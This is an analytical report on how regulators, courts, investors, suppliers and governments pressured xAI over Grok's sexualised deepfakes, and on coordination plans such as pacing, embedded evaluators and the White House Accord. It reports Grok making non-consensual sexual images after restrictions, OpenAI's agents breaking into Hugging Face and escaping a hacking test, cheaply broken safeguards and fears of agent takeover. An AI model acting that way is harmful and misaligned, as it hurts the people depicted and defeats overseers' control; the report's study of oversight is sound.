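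By then Ofcom, the British media regulator, had opened an investigation that could end in a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On 14 January, the same day as X's announcement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced his own investigation (Bloomberg Law, *Musk's xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images*, 2026). Two days later he ordered xAI to stop the creation and distribution of such images immediately (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Nobody outside the company can tell which government led it to act, but together they got a restriction within a week of the first ban.

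In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people despite the restriction, even when the user told it that the subject had not consented, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about this.

Ofcom has obtained the most specific changes since then. It could not investigate images made in the standalone Grok service, as opposed to Grok's account on X, because of gaps in British law. xAI still agreed in January to block pictures of real people in revealing clothes there too. In October 2026, Ofcom listed further restrictions that followed its talks with the company. People with British internet addresses can no longer use standalone Grok to make, view or share pornographic images, and companions such as "Ani" no longer hold sexually explicit conversations with British users. X also closed a gap that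 had let accounts without an age check see some pornography.

The two restrictions on pornography apply only in Britain, and users could probably get around the one based on internet addresses by routing their traffic through another country. But the restrictions show that xAI can limit the product when it wants to. They also suggest that a regulator can win concessions by negotiating while it has a related case open, even on matters outside its formal powers. As of October, Ofcom had still not decided whether X had broken the law. It would have to issue a provisional finding and hear X's reply before it could impose a fine.

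The European Commission opened its own investigation in January and had not reached a decision by early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) examined the three annual risk reports that X had filed under the Act and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One called child abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but rated its spread on X a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely tied to it. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in the same week as her article, but she doubts that it will help if the Commission does not enforce the Digital Services Act.

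There is some evidence that a European fine can change X's conduct. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over matters unrelated to Grok, including its blue checkmarks. By July 2026 the EU had accepted X's plan to fix its advertising database, give researchers free access to public data and pay for an outside audit, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. The EU board that advises on such cases considered the plan insufficient. X is also asking a court to annul the fine.

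### The Virginia and Oregon lawsuits

On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over Grok's images. Both used consumer protection law, which let them argue that the companies had misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, said that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", meant to push a lagging product to X's users. His complaint cites published instructions in which xAI told Grok to "assume good intent" and said that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. He also argued that the limit on non-paying users only made the images profitable.

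xAI replied the same day. It said that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and evaded its safeguards, that it screens every request before Grok makes an image and every image afterwards, and that it had strengthened these protections early in the year. It has also sued at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make child abuse material. This defence blames users, as Musk did in January, and has the same weakness, since plain requests seem to have been enough for most of the images.

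Virginia wants a court order against further violations, the return of any improper gains and $2,500 for each wilful violation. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. Ten thousand would come to $25 million, which is very little for SpaceX. If the court counted one violation for each of a million accounts in Virginia, the total would be $2.5 billion.

xAI also faces more than a dozen suits from individuals and one from the city of Baltimore, which Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* mentions. In the British case of Jess Asato, a member of parliament, the company argues that an obviously fictitious image cannot breach anyone's privacy. In September a federal judge in California refused to move a proposed class action to Texas or put it on hold. The courts have not yet forced any change in Grok, but they can require documents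 and testimony. Those may eventually show whether xAI's managers expected what happened in January.

### Investors

In May 2026, before SpaceX's stock-market debut, former OpenAI employees and AI safety groups wrote to prospective SpaceX shareholders, who could have demanded stricter rules at xAI before buying but do not seem to have done so. SpaceX sold its shares on 12 June at $135 each, and xAI's framework without numeric limits took effect 18 days later. On 20 October the shares closed at $147.79, about 9% above the offer price, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

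SpaceX has warned investors about commercial risks in its AI business. It expects to need sustained investment before that business is consistently profitable, and its third-quarter filing shows that two unnamed customers provided 51% of the whole company's revenue. Shareholders can easily price those risks, but they have no comparable way to price the lack of a test for loss of control. A large judgment for Virginia might lead them to try, though shareholders who fear lawsuits over images may still have no view on the risk from pathogens.

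### Anthropic's lease

Anthropic is probably the larger of those two customers. Under agreements made in May 2026, it rents about 325,000 Nvidia processors in SpaceX's Colossus data centres. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* gives the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with lower fees in the first two months. After the first three months, the deal can end on 90 days' notice. Musk called it a 180-day lease and said SpaceX wanted to be able to take the capacity back if needed.

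The arrangement has grown since. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, identified Anthropic as the customer that provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter. That is about $5.0 billion, compared with $3.75 billion for three months at $1.25 billion a month. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* reports newer figures, taken from Anthropic's disclosures, of up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027.

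In theory, Anthropic has more leverage over xAI than any regulator does. Its payments made up about two-thirds of the $7.56 billion that SpaceX's AI business took in that quarter, and the business made an operating profit of only $431 million. If Anthropic left and nobody took its place, the business would lose far more than any fine yet imposed. Anthropic could in principle set conditions for staying, such as outside tests of Grok before each release.

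Anthropic would find the threat hard to carry out, because it would have to replace hundreds of thousands of processors within months while OpenAI and Google went on training. SpaceX, which also rents to Google and Reflection AI, might find another tenant or use the machines for Grok. The right to reclaim the machines gives Musk leverage over Anthropic too. Neither company has publicly linked the lease to safety, and xAI dropped its numeric limits in the second month of the lease.

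The lease also helps pay for a less careful rival. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the third quarter, and Anthropic's payments equaled almost a third of that. SpaceX is training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, one of the sites Anthropic uses. xAI cannot use processors while Anthropic is renting them, but SpaceX says it has enough for both.

### OpenAI and Cursor

OpenAI did use its commercial leverage when it threatened to withdraw its models from Cursor after SpaceX bought the coding tool. OpenAI's notice of 28 August, *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), attributes its distrust of SpaceX to its experience of Musk's companies breaking contracts. According to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, after Musk bought Twitter, it broke its contract with OpenAI, and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. Shah and Kalia reported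 that the change of ownership gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel.

OpenAI extended access when its November cut-off date arrived, and announced the new agreement 96 days after its first notice. OpenAI says SpaceX accepted stronger protections, but OpenAI also compromised by agreeing in December to provide Cursor with its most capable models, after refusing in August to supply any new ones.

This is the clearest case of xAI's owner accepting a specific condition to avoid a specific loss, but neither side has explained what the protections are or why OpenAI changed its mind. According to Clubic, TechCrunch guessed that OpenAI wanted revenue before its own stock-market debut, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a $60 billion purchase and perhaps win OpenAI as a data-centre tenant. The threat was also weaker than it looked. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding*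 (2026) points out that programmers could have kept using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own accounts, and that a withdrawal would have helped OpenAI's competing product Codex.

OpenAI was protecting its own models. The published terms don't require xAI to test Grok more thoroughly or refuse more requests. A supplier could ask for that, but it would have to put public safety ahead of its own sales, and OpenAI's return to Cursor suggests that sales are a strong incentive.

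### Washington's support

The federal government has mostly weakened the pressure on xAI to change. On 14 July 2025, six days after Grok praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar ones for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In September the General Services Administration agreed to offer Grok to federal agencies for 42 cents per agency. In January 2026, during the image scandal, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks. Lower-level officials objected to Grok on safety grounds, but their leaders went ahead.

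The Pentagon had probably been planning its July contract for months, so the timing does not show that officials approved of Grok's conduct. But a large customer can set conditions before it buys, and there is no public sign that either agency required xAI to publish a model card or pass an outside test. xAI learned that it could still win government business after a scandal.

The Justice Department has also sided with Musk's companies in court. In July 2026 it moved to intervene in a civil rights lawsuit over the gas turbines that power an xAI data centre, and in September it backed X's attempt to overturn the European fine, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). The Commission says it will defend the fine. If Washington's support makes European officials more hesitant to act against Grok, it will weaken one of the few regulators that can fine xAI's owner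 enough to affect its finances.

### The levers compared

The table gives the delay between each form of pressure and xAI's next relevant step, whether or not the pressure caused it.

| Lever | What xAI did next | How soon | Did it last to December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism by Barak and Marks, July 2025 | Published a framework and the Grok 4 card | About five weeks | Cards yes, numeric limits no |
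| Warning from 44 attorneys general, August 2025 | Nothing visible | – | – |
| Report that xAI had broken its honesty limit, autumn 2025 | Narrowly met the limit with Grok 4.1 | Under two months | No, it dropped the limit in June 2026 |
| SB 53 | Published a framework to comply | Two days before the law took effect | Yes, but with less definite rules and one late card |
| EU code of practice | Signed the safety chapter; later adopted the code's four risks | 11 months to the new framework | Yes, without public thresholds |
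| Bans and investigations, January 2026 | Restricted edits of real people | Within a week of the first ban | Partly; Grok still made such images in February |
| Ofcom's continued talks | Restricted pornography and companions | Within nine months | In force in October, in Britain only |
| Virginia and Oregon lawsuits | Defended its existing safeguards | Same day | Too early to tell |
| Letter to SpaceX investors, May 2026 | Nothing visible; dropped its numeric limits in June | – | – |
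| Anthropic's lease | Nothing visible on safety | – | – |
| OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor | Accepted protections for OpenAI's models | 96 days | Too early to tell |

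## Which plans fail if one developer refuses to cooperate?

One careful company can start some published plans for managing advanced AI on its own, while others lose much of their value if a single capable developer keeps developing AI at full speed. The table sorts six plans by whose agreement they need.

| Plan | Who has to agree | Effect of one frontier developer's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Raising standards by example | One company | Its own models stay as risky as before |
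| A leader spends its lead on safety | The leading company | The leader can wait only until that developer catches up |
| Agreed pacing | Every developer close to the front | All the participants face the same time limit |
| Binding national rules | One government | Little at home, if the government enforces the rules |
| International agreement on chips | The United States and China, then other countries with many chips | Little, unless a government shelters the developer |
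| Deterrence between states | No developer, but rival states must be able to sabotage each other | It may provoke an attack on its data centres |

### Raising standards by example

Anthropic's founders bet that a careful company could improve how the others behave. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he expects it to work: Anthropic publishes its safety techniques for others to adopt, and "responsible practices would inspire the best talent and encourage other companies to match us". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

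A plan that relies on developers copying each other's safeguards can still help if one refuses. If OpenAI and Google copy a safeguard and xAI does not, the public is still safer from accidents at OpenAI and Google. But an attacker can use the model from the company that didn't copy it, so the plan may achieve little against misuse until the last capable developer follows. Amodei responds that pressure from recruits, customers and the press is stronger than people think. He adds that well-built AI will be among the best tools for defending against other developers' carelessly built AI.

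xAI's record partly supports him, since it published the Grok 4 model card about five weeks after researchers at two rivals complained. Pressure through recruitment probably works less well on a company whose owner tells staff that velocity is what matters, because engineers who want more caution are less likely to apply there. Amodei also concedes that the plan has a cost. A leading company can pull the others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

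### Spending a lead on safety

A company that is ahead can also pause and use the time to make its models safer. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described this option in a 2025 forum post, *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. It is meant for a situation in which governments do little to help and the leading company is two to nine months ahead of companies less willing to spend time on safety. A careful company in second place therefore does not reduce the lead. Greenblatt treats the plan as a fallback and would prefer one with government support.

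If the leading developer stops improving its models completely, it can work on safety for only as long as its lead lasts before a non-participating rival overtakes it. A six-month lead allows up to six months of safety work. If the plan requires all six months, a developer with a two-month lead could finish only a third of the work before being overtaken.

Amodei (2026) hopes for more time than that, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The next table shows how much of the work a lead would leave time for.

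| Lead over the nearest non-participant | Six months of work | One year of work | Two years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 33% | 17% | 8% |
| 4 months | 67% | 33% | 17% |
| 6 months | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 9 months | 100% | 75% | 38% |

Slowing down instead of stopping spreads the time out but doesn't add any. Let L be the lead in months and r the leader's speed as a fraction of the rival's. The rival catches up after

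L ÷ (1 − r) months.

If the leader slows to half speed, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. In that time the leader makes progress that would have taken six months at full speed, so it still gains only six months for safety.

A real leader would have less time than this. It can't measure its lead exactly, and if it believes the lead is between two and six months, it can count on only two. Its rival may also learn from the models and papers the leader has published.

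The best public figures on how far xAI trails are Musk's own forecasts. On 24 September 2026 he said that SpaceX would probably match Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-6 in two to three months, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. On 10 November he again said two to three months, this time for Grok 5 to pass Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic rates about level with Fable 5.1 on most work. The target had hardly changed, so by his forecasts xAI was no closer to it after seven weeks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, so the later forecast implies that Anthropic has a lead of four to five months. That is less than half of the shorter period Amodei wants.

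The careful companies can slow down only until the nearest non-participant catches up. Suppose xAI is four months behind them and the strongest Chinese developer, which won't slow down, is eight months behind. If xAI also refuses, the careful companies have four months instead of eight. If the Chinese developer is only three months behind, xAI's refusal makes no difference, because the careful companies would have to speed up again before xAI caught up.

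Amodei sets the same limit on his own plan. He wrote that any slowdown among democracies will be "limited by the lead" their companies hold over authoritarian countries (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If American companies slowed down by more than that, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead.

It is unclear whether xAI or a Chinese developer is closer to the leaders. In July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored three points higher than Grok 4.5 on a general index. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the Western lead, and he expects everyone else to find it hard to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. If he is right on both points, Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down for a good while whatever xAI did.

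### Pacing by agreement

Amodei published his proposal because two developments that summer worried him. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thought a more capable and equally uncontrolled swarm of agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months.

He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability without stopping development, and divided it into three steps:

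1. Each frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with continuing access much like an employee's. They check whether it follows its own safety rules and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

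Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei wrote that the second "requires industry-wide coordination", so one refusal can do serious damage. The companies that slowed down would lose customers to the one that refused, and its progress would limit how long they could wait. Amodei calls on governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and says that some forms of coordination on pace will need government support. To lengthen the lead over China, he backs export limits on advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft, as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

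For the third step, ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes several levels of agreement that Amodei considers possible. He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. If another country cheats, one that observes the ban loses almost nothing, but one that observes the speed limit could fall behind. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would be a small strategic loss, and compares it to Cold War limits on missiles. But those limits depend on each side being able to count the other's missiles, and progress inside a data centre is much harder to observe.

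Pacing also burdens some companies more than others. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Suppose xAI would need six months to overtake Anthropic at present speeds. If every company halved its speed, xAI would need a year. A company that expects to take the lead therefore has the most to lose from an agreement, even if it shares all of Amodei's fears.

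### Plans that rely on governments

A national law does not need a developer's consent. Amodei's November essay outlines one with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under such a law, the government could punish xAI for refusing to comply.

How well a law constrains an uncooperative developer depends on how much it requires. California's SB 53 lets each company write its own framework, so xAI can comply by writing a vague one. A fixed standard would leave it less discretion. But a national law covers foreign developers only when they do business in the country, and it does not restrict what they train at home.

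The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, wants an international agreement to stop anyone from building it until it is safe to do so. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a draft written for MIRI. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a hundredth of SB 53's threshold. Members would enforce the ban by tracking AI chips and monitoring any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors.

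Scher and colleagues' draft agreement assumes that the parties do not trust each other, so it relies heavily on inspection. A single company could hardly hold out against it, because frontier training needs huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers, and nobody can hide a data centre the size of xAI's Colossus 2. A state that stayed outside would be a bigger problem, and the draft lets members act against such a state if it pursues superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet, and that better training methods could make the limits on computing power less effective.

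Another plan requires no agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a form of deterrence between states called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, wrote the paper with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who later took charge of Meta's AI work. If one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, first by covert means such as cyber attacks on training runs and, in the extreme case, by striking data centres. The threat of sabotage should discourage every state from trying.

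If an American developer ignored its rivals' restraint and rushed towards superintelligence, Russia or China might attack its computers, so the American government would have a strong reason to rein it in. But deterrence would do little to prevent the failures xAI is known for, because no foreign power would bomb a data centre over a chatbot's easily bypassed biology filter. For misuse, Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on a second part of their strategy, which keeps chips, model weights and dangerous abilities away from terrorists, but a careless developer can still undermine that part.

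### What xAI agreed to in September 2026

Events in September 2026 tested whether xAI would join the others. Berkowitz writes that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, although he signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a pause.

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday 12 September. An hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

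Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Musk's reply did not outline any policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Holding back releases would help prevent misuse by customers, but it would do much less about the dangers that prompted the essay, which arise inside the companies. About 95% of the agents that escaped during OpenAI's hacking test in July ran on a model the company was using only internally, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

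Twelve days after endorsing Amodei, Musk made the forecast about matching Fable and GPT-6. When a user replied that Anthropic and OpenAI might have better models by then, he said that SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could be in "pole position" in about six months. That is hard to reconcile with pacing, though it would be unfair to read much into one boast to investors and fans.

The governments were no keener on a slowdown. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb China's AI development. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know they wanted favourable regulation or votes.

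On 29 September Musk signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence along with Trump and the heads or presidents of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had begun thinking about such a pact at a state dinner the week before, a source told Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. The Accord fits on one page and describes four layers of control for each company:

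- It monitors the abilities and alignment of its models in training and in use, in areas such as hacking and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

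The Accord's controls do not include pacing, so xAI could sign it and still develop models as fast as it liked. The Accord also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated security agreements with companies for the American government criticises the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. By this account, the only firm promise is that the companies "will meet regularly" to set standards. The text is a little stronger than that, because it also says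 that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Another critique, *Incumbent Advantage*, argues that every signatory already had all four layers and that the Accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded. The first claim is roughly true of Anthropic but doubtful for xAI, which named no outside safety tester in its Grok 4.5 model card. A proper outside audit could therefore be a real change for the least careful signatory.

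The Accord's six signatories, including SpaceX, agreed to some deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies will form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. In its latest known position, xAI has accepted an outside auditor in principle but has announced no limit on the pace of its own development.

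### What the companies have delivered

Anthropic acted first. In September Amodei named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and in November he wrote that Anthropic had begun to work with embedded evaluators. Under his plan, they get offices, access badges and company laptops. This is stronger than an outside test of a finished model because the evaluators can also examine how the company trains the model and uses it internally.

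OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes what each will do:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. It expects to test OpenAI's monitoring as well.
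- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce is the fourth assessor.

The dispute is over whether this meets Altman's 12 September pledge of employee-like access. The November agreements give assessors access "based on what each evaluation needs" to some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and unfinished versions of models. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says this access falls short of the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. Former OpenAI safety researchers also objected to the conditions.

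Under the publication terms, OpenAI may remove confidential material from Apollo's reports, even if it is evidence for the reports' conclusions, but it may not remove material because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

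Mowshowitz is probably right about the pledge. An employee would not normally need a new agreement for each question, and Apollo leaves after four months. But OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still extend the access. OpenAI has a better case under the Accord, which asks only for an independent auditor or evaluator. This weak common standard may have had the side effect of giving OpenAI an easier promise to keep than the one Altman had made.

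Google, Meta and xAI have disclosed much less. Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's plan, and Zuckerberg praised the Accord's "multiple layers of audits and reviews", but none of the three companies has a widely reported agreement on embedded evaluators. The Accord's deadline for hiring an auditor is 31 December, so the companies aren't late under it. Of the four other chief executives, only Altman promised to match Anthropic's first step, so xAI has not broken a promise by failing to take it.

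### Antitrust law

Even willing companies may not be free to agree on a slower pace. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight, courts treat some agreements, including plain limits on output, as illegal without weighing any benefits, and judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

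A promise by several companies to slow down together looks like a limit on output under antitrust law. If a court treated it as one, arguing that it improves safety would probably not make it legal. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research and each set its own timetable, but they would then have no common pace. An existing law on cooperative research offers only partial protection.

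A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to offer worse products and to improve them more slowly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The case looks weak on the public evidence, because the statements of 12 September set no rate, date or limit, and Musk was soon promising faster progress. But private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, so even a weak case gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the company out of talks about the pace of development.

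The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's promise of regular meetings might serve as the narrow waiver that Amodei wants. The promise may reassure the companies that this administration will not prosecute them for discussing safety standards. But a one-page document without legal force cannot change the Sherman Act or stop private lawsuits. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, attended the lunch where the companies signed. He had described their safety campaign as an attempt to shut out competitors.

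Antitrust law most hinders agreed pacing, the plan that needs the most companies. A company does not need an agreement with anyone to follow a good example, take in evaluators or use up its own lead. Altman similarly said that OpenAI need not wait for a law or an exemption before it worked on safety. Limits that a legislature imposes also carry much less antitrust risk for companies than limits they agree among themselves.

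### Remedies for a refusal

One remedy is an agreement that takes effect only when enough companies have joined. No company then has to fear slowing down alone, which was the fear that drove players to the lowest effort in the minimum-effort experiments. The difficulty is deciding how many companies to require. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of joining. The chance that all five join is 0.9⁵, or 59%, while the chance that at least four join is 92%. If the agreement needs all five, each of them has a veto. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 has never entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named countries, some of which have refused.

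If the agreement needs only four companies, it can start without xAI, but xAI's progress then limits how long it can last. It would make more sense to base the terms on how far each company is behind the leader than on how many companies join. The members could agree to slow down once every company less than, say, six months behind the leader had joined, and to speed up again if an outsider came within two months of the leader. A company that was far behind could then refuse without stopping the others.

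Outside verification can show the members of an agreement that nobody is cheating, but it cannot make xAI join. According to Homeland Security News Wire, American law requires security agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. Embedded evaluators could make an agreement verifiable. They could also confirm that a company was keeping to a limit without revealing how capable its models were, which would be useful if teams take more risks when they know a rival is close behind, as the race model predicts.

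Members could also reserve benefits for each other, as the careful players did when they shut careless ones out of their groups. They might share warnings about new jailbreaks or fund joint research that outsiders can't use. It would be hard to exclude xAI from many benefits, because it owns enormous computing capacity that its rivals need. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) points out that Anthropic rents a great deal of it even though Musk has publicly criticised its chatbot Claude. Competitors that jointly refused to deal with a company could also face an antitrust claim for a group boycott.

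A government could offer better rewards, such as buying AI only from companies with embedded evaluators or protecting members from antitrust suits over safety agreements. Antitrust protection alone would not attract a company that doesn't want to coordinate. Federal contracts might, but xAI has already won some without any public requirement for an outside safety test.

Of these remedies, only a legal minimum applies to a company that refuses to join. The Accord says that it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law. Mowshowitz reports in *A 'Morally Binding' White House Accord on AI Safety* that House Speaker Mike Johnson has said a little oversight through transparency and outside audits would be appropriate. Karpf goes further and objects to letting the industry police itself at all.

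*Incumbent Advantage* raises the concern that such a law would favour the six signatories, who helped to write the standard and can afford to meet it, over open-weight developers and smaller rivals. Lawmakers could reduce that problem by covering only the largest models, as SB 53 does. Exempting every open-weight model would leave an obvious gap, since the best of them were as strong as Grok by July 2026.

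If Congress turned the Accord into law, xAI would have to let an auditor examine safeguards that FAR.AI broke for $58, and its board would have to read the result. That could do a lot to reduce misuse if the law also required the company to fix what the auditor found. But it would not slow any developer down unless Congress added a speed limit like the one in Amodei's November outline. xAI would then have to slow down with its American rivals, and their lead over Chinese developers would determine how long they could all sustain the slowdown.
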